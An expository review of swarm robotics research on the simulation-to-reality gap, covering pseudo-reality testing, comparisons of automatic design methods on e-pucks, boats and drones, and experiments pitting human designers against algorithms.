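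The method's drawback is that it needs real robots during the design, and for a swarm each test may involve 20 of them. As of 2021, Hasselmann and colleagues knew of no one who had used it in swarm robotics. Birattari's gardener, who has no time for tests, could not use it.

### Testing in a pseudo-reality

Ligot and Birattari replace the robot tests with a pseudo-reality, a second simulation model that the design algorithm never uses. Francesca and colleagues had seen a rank inversion in two missions, foraging and aggregation, where EvoStick beat Vanilla in simulation but lost to it on real e-pucks. To build their first pseudo-reality, Ligot and Birattari adjusted the noise settings in ARGoS by trial and error until controllers designed with the original settings showed the same inversion under the new ones. Later, they also drew models at random from a range of settings.

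| Noise setting | Design model | Hand-picked model | Range for random models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel speed (standard deviation) | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 to 0.20 |
| Proximity reading (largest error) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 to 0.10 |
| Light reading (largest error) | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0 to 1.50 |
| Ground reading (largest error) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 to 0.10 |
| Locating a neighbour (chance of failure) | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.70 to 1.00 |

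The biggest change is to the light sensors. Their readings range from 0 to 1, so an error of up to 0.90 makes a single reading almost worthless.

In *On Mimicking the Effects of the Reality Gap with Simulation-Only Experiments* (2018), Ligot and Birattari report that both the performance drop and the rank inversion appeared without any robots. In a follow-up, *Simulation-only experiments to mimic the effects of the reality gap* (2020), they designed controllers on each of the two models and tested them on both. The models differed only in their noise settings, so a difference in complexity could not explain the drop. Many researchers had assumed that controllers fail on robots because reality is more complex than simulation. The randomly drawn models gave similar results.

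These experiments show that a change of model alone can cause such failures. They are weak evidence that pseudo-reality can predict failures, because Ligot and Birattari hand-picked one model, and tuned the range for the random models, to reproduce a known result.

### How good the predictions are

Their 2022 study was a fairer test. Ligot and Birattari took the 1,021 controllers from earlier studies, whose real scores they knew, and compared three forecasts: the score in the design model, the score in the hand-picked model and the score in one randomly drawn model. They measured the error of a forecast as

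((predicted score − real score) / real score)².

The table gives the square root of the median error, so 100% means the forecast was typically wrong by as much as the real score. It also shows how often each forecast was right about which of two controllers from the same study was better.

| | Design model | Hand-picked model | One random model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical error, all controllers | 100% | 51% | 64% |
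| Evolved neural networks | about 510% | 100% | 126% |
| Modular controllers | 32% | 30% | 32% |
| Controllers by people | 28% | 24% | 30% |
| Better controller identified, all pairs | 47% | 54% | 51% |
| Pairs from the same family | 45% | 46% | 45% |
| Pairs from different families | 51% | 67% | 60% |

The three families are neuroevolution, modular design and human design. The design model overestimated the performance of evolved neural networks about sixfold, and using pseudo-reality greatly improved the forecasts. It made little difference for the other two families, whose forecasts were already much closer.

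The hand-picked model was less reliable for choosing between controllers. It was right about two thirds of the time when the controllers came from different families, but no better than chance when they came from the same family. It can therefore help a designer compare a network with a state machine, but is little help in choosing between two state machines. Ligot and Birattari also calculated the regret, the share of the better controller's real score that a user loses by following the forecast. Averaged over all pairs, including those ranked correctly, the regret fell only from 26% with the design model to 22% with the hand-picked one.

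Taking the median score from 50 random models reduced the typical error from 64% to 54%, and results with ten models were not significantly different. Models that differed more from the design model were not clearly better or worse predictors, so the size of the difference does not help in choosing a pseudo-reality.

All 1,021 controllers were for the e-puck, and the collection included more foraging and aggregation missions like those used to tune the models. The predictions may be less accurate for another robot or an outdoor mission.

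### A decision with two controllers

Suppose a designer has controllers A and B for the gathering mission but can test only one on real robots. She first runs both in the design simulator and in five pseudo-realities. The scores in this example are invented.

| Simulation | Controller A | Controller B |
|---|---|---|
| Design simulator | 15,000 | 12,000 |
| Pseudo-reality 1 | 9,200 | 11,100 |
| Pseudo-reality 2 | 13,800 | 11,600 |
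| Pseudo-reality 3 | 4,100 | 10,400 |
| Pseudo-reality 4 | 7,500 | 9,800 |
| Pseudo-reality 5 | 6,300 | 10,900 |
| Median of the five | 7,500 | 10,900 |

Controller A scores higher than B in the design simulator but lower in four of the five pseudo-realities. Across the pseudo-realities, A's median score is half its score in the design simulator, while B's median is only 9% below its own, so the designer puts B on the robots.

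B may be the wrong choice. Its four wins out of five depend on which noise settings the designer included, so they don't mean it has an 80% chance of being better on real robots. The real robots may behave most like pseudo-reality 2, where A wins. The five models also share the original simulator's friction. If B's robots have to push past one another at the edge of the disc, they may jam on the laboratory floor, and none of the five tests would reveal this. Suppose B scores 10,000 on the robots and A would have scored 12,500. The regret is then 20%, but the designer won't know this unless she also tests A.

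Her confidence should also depend on how the controllers were produced. If A is an evolved network and B is a Chocolate state machine, the 2022 results support trusting the pseudo-realities. If Chocolate produced both, she has little reason to prefer B and should try to test both on real robots. *Towards applied swarm robotics* (2025), a perspective article from IRIDIA, recommends pseudo-reality as the minimum check on simulation results when robot tests are not possible, but warns that it cannot guarantee reliability in the real world.

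### Would a better simulator close the gap?

A competing explanation is that the gap between simulated and real performance comes from specific modelling errors that engineers can find and correct. Hasselmann and colleagues themselves saw real e-pucks get stuck against walls and each other where simulated ones slipped past. They also noticed that real robots, unlike simulated ones, differed slightly in their sensors and motors, and that these differences disturbed the robots' orderly circular paths.

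Correcting such errors can help, as it seems to have done when Mattson and colleagues adjusted their simulated friction. In *Bridging The Gap Between Robot Simulations And Reality*, Meeden (1998) examined the usual practice of giving each simulated sensor independent noise and found that some real sensors fluctuate together, as light sensors might under a flickering lamp. Evolved controllers transferred better when the simulation included these correlations.

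Kuckling doubts that this approach will be enough for swarms, because no simulation matches reality exactly and detailed simulations of thousands of robots would need too much computing power. Hasselmann and colleagues add that a correction based on one method's failures in one mission may not help with other methods or missions. These are good reasons to want robust design methods, but they do not show that modelling errors are a minor cause of the gap.

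To test part of the rival account, Ligot and Birattari designed 80 controllers, half on each model, and ran each once on 20 e-pucks. If their hand-picked model predicted real scores better because it was more realistic, controllers designed on it should lose less performance on real robots. Chocolate's average loss was 29% with the original model and 25% with the hand-picked one, while EvoStick's was 81% and 86%. Either difference could be due to chance. The noise settings are therefore unlikely to be the main problem, but friction could still be, since changing the noise did not correct it.

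Hasselmann and colleagues also argue that the simulator must be reasonably accurate because randomly moving robots scored about the same in simulation and reality. But those robots turn away from obstacles and don't use light or neighbour readings, so errors in simulating those sensors, or in simulating how robots slide along a wall, would have little effect on their scores.

Results from a second robot support both accounts. In 2023, Kegeleirs, Birattari and colleagues designed controllers for swarms of three e-pucks and three Mercators, robots about three times as large with equivalent sensors. In simulation, EvoStick's controllers beat Chocolate's on the robot they were designed for but lost to them on the other one. Because this rank inversion occurred in simulation, differences between simulated and real friction cannot explain it. It is consistent with EvoStick having overfitted one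 robot's model. On real robots, however, EvoStick did better with Mercators than with e-pucks, the opposite of its simulated results. The gap between simulation and reality therefore also depends on the robot, perhaps because the simulator models some robots better than others.

Friction errors and overfitting could both contribute, since an algorithm can only exploit errors that exist in the simulator. To find out which matters more, researchers could measure real friction, correct it in ARGoS, and design both neural networks and modular controllers in the old and new versions. They would then test all the controllers on real robots, in missions not used in the correction. If friction is the main cause, networks designed in the new version should lose about as much performance on real robots as the modular controllers do. If overfitting is the main cause, they should still lose much more,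 because the algorithm would exploit other errors.

An easier test would be to save networks from different stages of one search and run them on the robots. If the search overfits, real scores should rise at first and then fall while simulated scores keep rising. A modelling error that affected all the networks equally would lower every real score, but later networks would still do better than earlier ones.

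## Testing automatically designed controllers on real robots

Ligot describes most research on automatic swarm design as feasibility studies. These show that a method can produce a working swarm, but not whether another method would have done better. Before their 2021 experiment, Hasselmann and colleagues knew of no published study that had compared neuroevolutionary methods on several missions with real robots.

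### Ten methods, five missions

The experiment covered nine versions of neuroevolution: CMA-ES and xNES, each with and without a hidden layer, four settings of NEAT, and EvoStick. Chocolate was the tenth design method. Each method produced ten controllers for each of five missions, 500 in total.

| Mission | Task | Time | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR-AGGREGATION | Gather on one of two black areas | 180 s | Robots on the fuller area, added up over time |
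| HOMING | Cross the arena to a black area | 120 s | Robots on the area at the end |
| FORAGING | Travel between black food sources and a white nest | 180 s | Round trips |
| SHELTER | Gather in a white shelter with walls on three sides | 180 s | Robots inside, added up over time |
| DIRECTIONAL-GATE | Drive through a gate from north to south | 120 s | Crossings in the right direction minus crossings in the wrong one |

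Nobody adapted a method to a mission or edited a controller after it was designed. The experimenters ran the controllers on 20 e-pucks in random order and kept the result of every run. Running each of the 500 controllers once takes almost 22 hours of robot time, not counting charging and setup, which helps explain why such comparisons are rare.

Counts of round trips and of robots in a shelter can't be compared directly, so Hasselmann and colleagues rescaled the scores for each mission. Zero is the worst score that any method's controller got on the real robots, and one is the best. Simulated scores could therefore exceed one, and many did.

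In simulation, the evolved networks matched Chocolate's controllers and sometimes beat them. All nine neuroevolutionary methods were significantly better than a random walk, in which each robot drives straight until it meets an obstacle, turns for a random time and drives on. On the real robots, all nine were significantly worse than Chocolate and barely ahead of the random walk, so they lost nearly everything the design process had gained.

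### Where the networks failed

Maps of the real robots' paths show clusters along the walls, which fits the friction problem already described. Small differences between individual e-pucks squashed the circular paths seen in simulation. These differences were most noticeable in FORAGING and DIRECTIONAL-GATE, where the group no longer moved together. Both problems got worse where many robots converged on a small area, as these missions often require.

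Chocolate's robots faced the same friction and individual differences, but their paths changed much less. Apart from Chocolate's smaller design space, one plausible reason is that its exploration behaviour turns a robot away from an obstacle and doesn't depend on several robots following equal circles.

### What the random walk says about the simulator

Hasselmann and colleagues take the random walk's stable scores as a sign that the simulator is reasonably faithful. No algorithm had tuned the random walk, so it could not have overfitted, and its scores should have changed if ARGoS were badly wrong about how fast e-pucks drive or when they detect a wall. Chocolate's good results support part of this argument, because they show that 20 e-pucks can perform all five missions and that the simulator is accurate enough to design controllers for them.

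The argument works better for some missions than for others. In DIRECTIONAL-GATE, robots that wander at random cross the gate in both directions, and the crossings largely cancel out, so their score would stay near zero even if the simulator were quite wrong about how often they cross. A fixed rule such as "drive towards the lamp and stop on black" would test the simulator harder, because it also depends on the light and ground sensors. Like the random walk, it involves no optimisation.

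### Moving a controller to another robot

A swarm's owner may switch to a newer robot model after the controller has been approved. In *Transferability in the Automatic Off-Line Design of Robot Swarms*, Kegeleirs, Garzon Ramos and colleagues (2024) asked whether a controller still works after such a change, and whether the method that designed it still works.

In a preliminary study from 2023, Kegeleirs, Birattari and colleagues tested swarms of three e-pucks or three of the larger Mercators. They had Chocolate and EvoStick each design ten controllers per robot type for each of three missions (aggregation, foraging and exploring a grid), which made 120 controllers. The Mercators had a top speed of 30 cm/s and the e-pucks 10 cm/s, and the team scaled the arenas to match. Sensor range also grew roughly in proportion to the robot's size, so the Mercators were close to enlarged e-pucks. In practice,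 switching to a different robot will often be a more drastic change.

Controllers designed by Chocolate and EvoStick did worse on the robot they were not designed for, though Chocolate's lost less performance. Running the design method again for the new robot gave the best results, and Kegeleirs and colleagues reached the same conclusion in 2024.

*Towards applied swarm robotics* calls this wider problem the deployment gap. A controller that works in a simulator or on one robot may not work on another robot. The article argues that researchers should routinely show that their swarms can cross this gap. It also suggests developing with a small, cheap robot as a stand-in for a more capable one. The 2023 results are a reason for some caution about this. EvoStick did better with real Mercators than with real e-pucks, so testing it only on the cheaper e-pucks would have underestimated it. For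 an approver, this means that a test report applies to one controller on one type of robot, and a new model of robot requires new tests.

### Evolved networks on open water

The strongest evidence that evolved networks can work outside simulation still comes from robot boats tested near Lisbon. *Evolution of Collective Behaviors for a Real Swarm of Aquatic Surface Robots* (Duarte, Costa and colleagues, 2016) reports four days of tests with up to ten boats in a partly enclosed body of water connected to the Tagus. Each boat was 60 cm long and cost about €300. Winds reached 40 km/h, and the boats drifted at 0.2 m/s on average, twice as fast as in the simulator.

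That simple simulator treated boats as circles on a flat surface and left out the physics of water, but the team had based the motion model on measurements of a real boat. In every trial, the simulator changed the number of boats, their starting positions and properties such as top motor speed, and added currents and sensor noise.

The team evolved networks for four tasks, running ten separate searches for each. They simulated the best network from each search, then tested the top three for each task on boats in the water, except in area monitoring, where they tested only one. Most tests used eight boats.

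| Task | Result on the water |
|---|---|
| Travel to a series of waypoints | All three networks did about as well as in simulation, without collisions |
| Spread out to 20 m from the nearest boat | One network was off by 2 m on average and the other two did considerably worse; in simulation, all three were off by about 1 m |
| Gather in one group | One network did better than in simulation, one did worse and one did about as well |
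| Monitor an area | Better than in simulation, because some real boats were faster than simulated ones |

The spreading task resembles the e-puck results on a small scale. The simulated boats held their positions by moving in small, slow circles, but the real boats made larger circles and drifted away. Three networks that performed almost the same in simulation therefore performed very differently on the water, and the team could not have used the simulated scores to choose among them.

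The swarm also coped with changes in its size. During a 15-minute monitoring run, the team removed four of the eight boats after five minutes and added two after ten. Coverage fell and rose roughly in proportion to the number of boats.

Duarte and colleagues did more for each task than Hasselmann's protocol would have allowed. They gave the networks inputs suited to the tasks, such as the direction of a waypoint, and they multiplied every score by a safety factor,

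S = 0.1 + 0.9 · min(3, d) / 3,

where d is the smallest distance in metres between any two boats during the trial. If two boats came within 1 m of each other once, S was 0.4 and the swarm lost 60% of its score. For a complete mission of measuring water temperature, people divided the work into five stages and set how long each network would run. The study also had no random walk, modular controller or hand-written rule for comparison. It shows that evolved networks can do these jobs outdoors, but not that they do them better than something simpler.

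### Learned controllers since 2025

Newer experiments use much larger networks than EvoStick's on more capable robots, but seldom with many robots at once. *Asymmetric physics enables efficient learning in quadrupedal robot swarms* (2026) reports one of the larger tests, with six four-legged robots in five real settings. Each robot steers using a single depth camera, without a map or messages from the others. The researchers trained the networks in simulation and transferred them to the robots without further training.

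Several drone experiments involved two or three robots. In *CrazyMARL* (2025), two small quadcopters carry a load hanging from cables. Both run the same network on board and send no messages to each other, but a motion-capture system gives each one the positions of the load and the other drone. In position-holding tests, the typical error rose from 6.4 cm in still air to 7.7 cm in a wind of 3.5 m/s. *Decentralized Real-Time Planning for Multi-UAV Cooperative Manipulation via Imitation Learning* (2025) trained a network to copy a "teacher" controller. On real drones, the network controlled the load's orientation as well as the teacher did but had a larger position error.

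*Local-Canonicalization Equivariant Graph Neural Networks for Sample-Efficient and Generalizable Swarm Robot Control* (2025) had two drones chase a third around two obstacles. When the researchers disabled one pursuer during a trial, the other continued the chase. As precautions, they flew the pursuers and the evader at different altitudes, made a drone pause when another came too close, and used slightly smaller obstacles than in training. Because of these precautions, the flights cannot show whether the network would have kept the drones apart by itself.

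*Leave It Better Than Found* (2026) used two wheeled robots in a household scenario. One pushed a box that stood for a table, and the other dealt with virtual dirt. The robot dealing with dirt behaved almost exactly as in simulation, but the one pushing the box often needed several attempts because the box slipped or did not turn far enough. Physical contact also caused trouble for the e-pucks, which got stuck against walls.

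*EgoSwarm* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested three wheeled robots with two arms each on much harder physical tasks. The robots passed laundry to one another and put it in baskets, loaded a box onto a cart and moved it, and laid out a flexible wire harness together. Each robot runs a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. It also receives short messages from the other robots.

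Liu and colleagues trained the model on about 50 hours of data from people doing collaborative tasks while wearing the same sensors as the robots. They also trained it on recordings of the robots, some of which were under remote control. They ran each method 30 times per task.

| Method | Laundry | Box | Wire harness | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 20% | 27% | 10% | 19% |
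| Separate models, no messages | 43% | 47% | 37% | 42% |
| Models with ordinary messages | 63% | 57% | 30% | 50% |
| One central model that sees everything | 80% | 50% | 47% | 59% |
| EgoSwarm | 80% | 73% | 63% | 72% |

This is a proper comparison on real robots, and the overall lead over the other decentralised methods is too large to be explained by chance in the trials. Average success fell to 22% when the team left out the human recordings. Average success was still 67% with 30% of messages lost and an extra delay of 0.1 seconds.

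EgoSwarm provides little evidence about the gap between simulation and reality, because its training data came from real people and real robots. Liu and colleagues list a single random seed for training, so the 30 trials per task seem to measure how reliably one trained model works, not how much the results would vary if they trained it again. The best method failed in 25 of 90 trials, a rate that many factory owners and householders would find too high.

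Controllers learned for larger teams tend to be tested only in simulation. In *Calibrate Once, Fly Any Team*, Mednikov and Gal (2026) trained controllers for up to 18 drones in a simple simulator, with a correction learned from a more detailed one, and tested them in the detailed one. The correction improved the results for every task and team size, but they left tests on physical drones to future work.

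### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in almost everything that could affect how well a controller transfers.

| Robots | Real-robot tests | How robots locate one another | What people added for the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 e-pucks | 500 controllers, five missions | Short-range signals, up to 0.7 m | The objective function |
| 3 e-pucks or 3 Mercators | 120 controllers, three missions | Short-range signals | The objective function |
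| 8 boats, in most tests | Up to three controllers per task | Satellite positions sent by Wi-Fi, up to 40 m | Suitable inputs, a penalty for near misses, selection of the best networks |
| 3 drones in a chase | Demonstration flights | Estimated positions in a common frame | Separate altitudes, pauses, smaller obstacles |
| 2 wheeled robots with a box | 20 trials per method | Motion capture | Virtual dirt |
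| 3 two-armed robots | 30 trials per task and method | Cameras, radio ranging and messages | Demonstrations and a written role for each robot |

Crowding probably matters a lot. Twenty e-pucks spread evenly over 4.91 m² are about half a metre apart, or seven times their width, and the missions then bring them together. Eight boats monitoring a hectare are about 35 m apart, or nearly 60 boat lengths, and their training penalised close approaches. An error in simulated friction between robots can ruin an e-puck mission without affecting the boats. *Towards applied swarm robotics* notes that many proposed uses involve sparse swarms, so the e-puck results may be too pessimistic for those. But crowding can't be the whole explanation, because EvoStick's controllers also tended to fail on real robots in swarms of three.

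Variation during training may be another reason. The boats' simulator changed motor speeds from trial to trial, while the e-pucks' simulator made all robots identical. Differences between robots were one of the faults that Hasselmann and colleagues saw. Researchers could easily test this explanation by giving each simulated e-puck slightly different wheels and sensors and repeating the neuroevolution.

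Most of the controlled comparisons between design methods come from IRIDIA and use simple robots and neural networks with between 50 and a few hundred weights. They therefore give little reason to distrust a large network trained for one task on robots with cameras.

The successes elsewhere have the opposite weakness, because teams chose the task, fitted the sensing and training to it, and usually tested a handful of robots. Researchers also have more reason to publish a demonstration that worked than one that failed. In 2025, *Towards applied swarm robotics* still found few convincing real-robot experiments with reinforcement learning for swarms. The work on quadrupeds and drones has added to that small number, but it doesn't show what happens when one method has to handle a series of missions without help, which is what Hasselmann and colleagues asked. A laboratory with no stake in AutoMoDe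 could find out by training larger networks for the same five missions, with varied friction and motors, and testing them alongside Chocolate.

### A test procedure

Someone who has to choose between design methods, or approve the output of one, can borrow the best features of these experiments:

1. Write down the missions, the score, the limits that no robot may break and the number of runs before testing begins.
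2. Have each method design several controllers for each mission, ten if possible, and test all of them. A team that had taken only one spreading network to the water in Lisbon could have reported either a good result or a poor one, depending on which it picked.
3. Include a trivial control, such as the random walk, and preferably a simple hand-written rule as well. Run both in simulation and on the robots.
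4. Draw the starting positions in advance. Use each arrangement once for every method and once in simulation, so that no method gets easier starts. *Leave It Better Than Found* paired its trials in this way.
5. Interleave the runs. If one method runs in the morning and another in the afternoon, flat batteries, dirty wheels or a change in the wind can look like a difference between methods.
6. If the robots need a safety layer, use the same one for every method, include it in the simulation and count how often it intervenes.
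7. Change nothing after the transfer, and keep every run, including the embarrassing ones.

The last rule is the hardest to follow, because a small repair is often obvious. Mattson and colleagues used a procedure that explicitly allows changes to both the simulator and the robots after real tests. This is a good way to develop a swarm, but the runs that prompted a change cannot count as evidence for the final version. After any change, the comparison has to start again for all the methods, with new starting positions.

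Ten arrangements give modest evidence. If two methods were equally good and no runs tied, one of them would win at least nine of ten paired runs about 2% of the time, and at least eight about 11% of the time. Nine wins are therefore reasonable grounds for preferring a method, but eight are not quite enough. Each pair should use a new controller from each method, because ten runs of one lucky controller are weak evidence about the method that produced it.

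For a single controller that is close to approval, the tests should also deliberately vary the conditions. *Sim-to-Real Transfer and Robustness Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Control with Integrated Perception* (2026) did this with one boat that collects floating waste. The researchers defined 14 conditions, including disturbances to the motor commands, and ran 15 goals under each, once in simulation and once on the water. The boat reached every goal in 23 of the 28 sets of trials. The five sets in which it missed a goal all involved strong disturbances to the motor commands, so the team learned which part of the system to watch. A swarm version would also need to vary the number of robots and how close together they start.

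## Comparing human designers with automatic methods

A designer considering a switch from hand design to an algorithm will want to know whether the algorithm does better than a person, not just better than a random walk. Francesca and colleagues knew of no controlled comparison between human designers and automatic methods before their own experiments. *An experiment in automatic design of robot swarms* (Francesca, Brambilla and colleagues, 2014) reports the first of their two studies, and the 2015 paper that introduced Chocolate reports both.

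### Five designers and five tasks

The designers were five doctoral students from one laboratory, each with about two years' experience in swarm robotics. They knew the ARGoS simulator and had worked with e-pucks or similar robots. Each defined one task, wrote a controller for another without restrictions on its design, and assembled a controller for a third from AutoMoDe's modules. They could not exchange information during the study.

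| Task | Defined by | Free design by | Restricted design by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gather in a shelter with one open side | Designer 1 | Designer 5 | Designer 4 |
| Form the largest connected network | Designer 2 | Designer 1 | Designer 5 |
| Cover the arena except for three black discs | Designer 3 | Designer 2 | Designer 1 |
| Cover a white square and surround a black disc | Designer 4 | Designer 3 | Designer 2 |
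| Gather on a black disc | Designer 5 | Designer 4 | Designer 3 |

In free design, the students wrote C++ code and could use debugging tools, the internet and their own old programs. In restricted design, they were limited to Vanilla's twelve modules and a maximum of four states, and a program drew the state machine for them. In both cases, they had four hours per task and could test in simulation but not on real robots.

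Vanilla and EvoStick had 200,000 simulated runs per task, or about 278 days of simulated time. A person could watch 120 two-minute runs in four hours at normal speed, although the designers could speed up the display or switch it off. The designers could also see what the robots were doing wrong, while the algorithms received only a score. Francesca and colleagues describe the resources as similar, with a slight advantage for the people, because the algorithms finished in less than four hours. That comparison uses elapsed time, and the processors in their computer cluster did more than 900 hours of work in total.

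Each controller then ran ten times on 20 e-pucks. The first study tested four methods on five tasks, which made 200 runs in total. The second study dropped EvoStick and the free designers and added Chocolate, which left three methods and 150 runs. It reused the controllers that Vanilla and the restricted designers had already produced.

### Who did better

In the first study, the restricted designers came first overall and Vanilla second. Both were significantly better than the free designers and EvoStick. In the second study, Chocolate came first, ahead of the restricted designers and Vanilla. The results on individual tasks were less uniform.

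| Task | First study, real robots | Second study, real robots |
|---|---|---|
| Shelter | Restricted designer and Vanilla ahead of free designer and EvoStick | Chocolate significantly ahead of restricted designer, who was significantly ahead of Vanilla |
| Largest network | Restricted designer and EvoStick ahead; Vanilla significantly better than free designer | Chocolate and restricted designer level, Vanilla significantly worse |
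| Coverage with forbidden areas | All four within a few centimetres | All three within two centimetres |
| Square and disc | EvoStick significantly worse than the other three, which were about level | Chocolate had the best median, but its lead was significant only over Vanilla |
| Gathering on black | Vanilla slightly ahead of both designers and significantly ahead of EvoStick | Chocolate and Vanilla both significantly ahead of restricted designer |

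Chocolate's overall win over the restricted designers therefore comes mainly from two tasks, the shelter and gathering on black. Chocolate was never tested against the free designers. Francesca and colleagues infer that it would beat them too, because the restricted designers had beaten them. This inference is plausible, but it combines results from two separate experiments.

EvoStick failed badly on the square-and-disc task, where four runs ended with no robot on the square or none on the edge of the disc, but it did well on the network task. The arena for the network task had no obstacles, coloured patches or lamp, and the robots had to spread out without losing contact. The evolved controller may have done well there because the robots had less reason to crowd against walls or each other, where the simulator is least accurate.

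### Hand-written code also lost performance

In the shelter, network and gathering tasks, the free designers' controllers scored worse on real robots than in simulation. In the shelter task, their scores dropped far less than EvoStick's. The restricted designers' controllers generally transferred better to real robots.

This is hard to explain if the reality gap comes from algorithms overfitting the simulator, because a person with four hours tries far fewer candidates and isn't looking for flaws in simulated friction. Francesca and colleagues argue that people face the same problem of generalisation as algorithms. A designer who is free to write any program can write one that works only under the conditions they observed.

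Ordinary modelling errors could produce the same result. In the network task, robots must estimate the distance to their neighbours, and the circuit board that measures it is imprecise and sensitive to battery level and lighting. These measurement errors would affect a rule such as "keep 24 cm from your neighbour" whether a person or an algorithm had chosen the number. In the second study, all the methods showed a noticeable gap on this task.

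### Why restriction may have helped

The designers had expected to do better when they could write whatever they liked, and Francesca and colleagues had expected the same. They explain the opposite result by the bias-variance trade-off, which they also use to explain AutoMoDe's advantage over neuroevolution.

There are at least two other explanations. The modules saved time, because a restricted designer began with working obstacle avoidance, while a free designer had to write it or adapt old code within the four hours. The modules had also performed well on real e-pucks in an earlier study of aggregation and foraging, so restricted designers benefited from past robot tests, while free designers had no access to robots. If either explanation is right, giving free designers a few more days or an afternoon with the robots might remove much of the difference. The team planned to study the effect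 of design time in later work.

The restricted designers clearly outperformed the free ones only in the shelter and network tasks. Different people wrote the two controllers for each task, but differences in skill are not an obvious explanation, because Designer 5 wrote both the free controller that did worse in the shelter task and the restricted controller that did better in the network task.

### What one controller per task can show

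For each method and task, all ten robot runs used the same controller, so they show how much that controller's score varied from run to run, but not how well another controller from the same method would have done.

Suppose two methods are equally good on average, but individual controllers vary so much that chance decides which method produces the better controller for each task. Over five tasks, one method or the other would win at least four about 38% of the time. With ten runs per controller, each of those wins could look convincing. The published confidence intervals don't include this variation between controllers, so they make the overall rankings look more certain than they are.

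The retests in the second study show that a controller's results can also vary over time. Vanilla's shelter controller had transferred well in the first study, but in the second it scored significantly worse on the robots than in simulation and clearly lost to the restricted designer's controller. Between the studies, the robots, batteries and lamps had aged, the team had updated the robots' firmware, and the arena had been rebuilt elsewhere. Francesca and colleagues were right to retest the old controllers instead of comparing Chocolate with the earlier scores.

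The second study also gave automatic design another attempt, while the human designers could not revise their controllers. After Vanilla lost to the restricted designers, the team replaced its search algorithm and tested the new version, Chocolate, on the same five tasks. The team probably had little room to fit Chocolate to those tasks, because they used the search algorithm's default settings, but new tasks would have made a cleaner test.

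### The authors' replies

Francesca and colleagues acknowledge that five people from one research group cannot represent all swarm designers. They defend the choice of doctoral students by pointing out that such students program a large share of the swarms in published research. They planned a larger study with experts from several groups, and considered letting people work in teams.

The five designers are also among the paper's authors, for credit and accountability. This may look like a conflict of interest, since their laboratory stood to gain if its own method won. However, none of the five had helped to invent AutoMoDe or Vanilla, they defined the tasks without knowing which methods would compete, and three other people analysed the results.

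The robot tests also had sensible safeguards. The team ran the controllers in random order and had the robots wander for 20 seconds before each run to randomise their positions. Francesca and colleagues have also published the first study's scores, all its videos and the original task descriptions, so outsiders can check the analysis.

The ban on robot tests during design is harder to defend as a picture of ordinary hand design, because designers who had robots available would test on them. The team limits its claim to a process in which a swarm goes straight from simulation to deployment. That process suits Birattari's gardener, but for a single important mission the comparison probably underestimates what people can do. The tasks were also simple, so the comparison provides little evidence of how people or automatic methods would handle difficult ones.

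### Ten designers and artificial pheromones

*Automatic design of stigmergy-based behaviours for robot swarms* (Salman, Garzón Ramos and Birattari, 2024) tested ten controllers from each design method on every mission, which avoided the problem of relying on a single controller. Stigmergy is coordination through traces left in the environment, as when ants follow a pheromone trail. The e-puck robots left trails by shining ultraviolet light on a coated floor, which turned from white to magenta and faded back in about 50 seconds. They could see the trails with a camera but could not exchange messages.

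| Method | What it produced | Effort per controller |
|---|---|---|
| Habanero, an AutoMoDe method | State machines built from seven behaviours and six conditions | 100,000 simulated runs |
| EvoPheromone, adapted from EvoStick | Neural networks with 427 weights | 100,000 simulated runs |
| Ten human designers | State machines built from Habanero's modules | Up to four hours |
| Random walk | A fixed rule | None |

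Eight robots had 180 seconds for each of four missions. Every controller ran once in simulation and once on the robots, and all the methods used the same set of starting positions.

| Mission | Result in simulation | Result on real robots |
|---|---|---|
| AGGREGATION: gather anywhere | The three design methods were level | Habanero significantly best |
| DECISION MAKING: choose a blue region over a less valuable green one, and stay after the coloured lights go out | Habanero and people level, EvoPheromone worse | Habanero first, people second, EvoPheromone no better than the random walk |
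| RENDEZVOUS POINT: pass through a gate to a green region, and stay after the lights go out | The three design methods were level | Habanero best, EvoPheromone worse than the random walk |
| STOP: keep moving until a blue light appears, then stand still | Habanero and people level, EvoPheromone worse | Same as in simulation |

Over all four missions, Habanero performed significantly better than the human designers, who performed significantly better than EvoPheromone and the random walk. This is better evidence than the 2015 result because it includes the variation between designers and between searches.

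The human-designed controllers matched Habanero's in simulation on every mission but performed worse on real robots in three missions. In AGGREGATION, the human designers had the robots lay pheromone trails continuously. The real robots got trapped in patches of their own pheromone and formed separate clusters. Habanero's robots left only short, occasional marks and kept looking for marks left by others.

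People and Habanero assembled the same modules, so the size of the design space cannot explain this difference. Restricting the modules may therefore reduce the reality gap without removing it, and the choice among the remaining controllers still matters. Salman and colleagues found that the people's controllers spent more time exploring and reacting to coloured walls, and less time reacting to pheromone. They say they cannot tell from their experiment how these behaviours affected the scores.

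STOP also shows an advantage of having a person involved. The blue light always came on between 70 and 90 seconds into the run. EvoPheromone's robots gradually drove to the walls and got stuck there at about the right time, without properly reacting to the light. This earned points in typical runs but missed the purpose of the mission. The controllers designed by people reacted to the light and used pheromone to warn robots that could not see it. Habanero's controllers did too, so an algorithm can find the intended solution even when the score does not require it.

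The human designers could have been stronger. They ranged from bachelor's students to postdoctoral researchers, and three of the ten had never worked with real robots, while four had no experience with the e-puck. Salman and colleagues also point out that stigmergy is hard to grasp intuitively, so these missions may have favoured an algorithm. The designers had to use Habanero's modules and could not write their own code, so the experiment compares two ways of assembling those modules, not automatic design with hand design as people normally practise it.

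### When people or algorithms miss a strategy

The robot-herding experiment in *Automatically designing robot swarms in environments populated by other robots* included three human designers. Five "shepherd" robots had to gather ten "sheep" robots, scatter them, or drive them into white areas. There were three kinds of sheep, which were attracted to magenta lights, repelled by cyan lights, or both, so there were nine combinations of mission and sheep. The designers and the algorithms had no information about the sheep's program and had to discover these reactions in simulation.

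Pistacchio and a neuroevolutionary method called EvoCMY both did significantly better than the human designers. The designers could use the same modules as Pistacchio, including the coloured lights, but they mostly made the shepherds push the sheep by driving close to them. They rarely discovered that colour worked better.

This fairly tests the search for an unknown reaction, in which 100,000 simulated runs are a large advantage. A designer who had read the sheep's program would probably have tried magenta at once. The experiment took place only in simulation and compared one human controller per scenario, tested ten times, with ten controllers from each algorithm.

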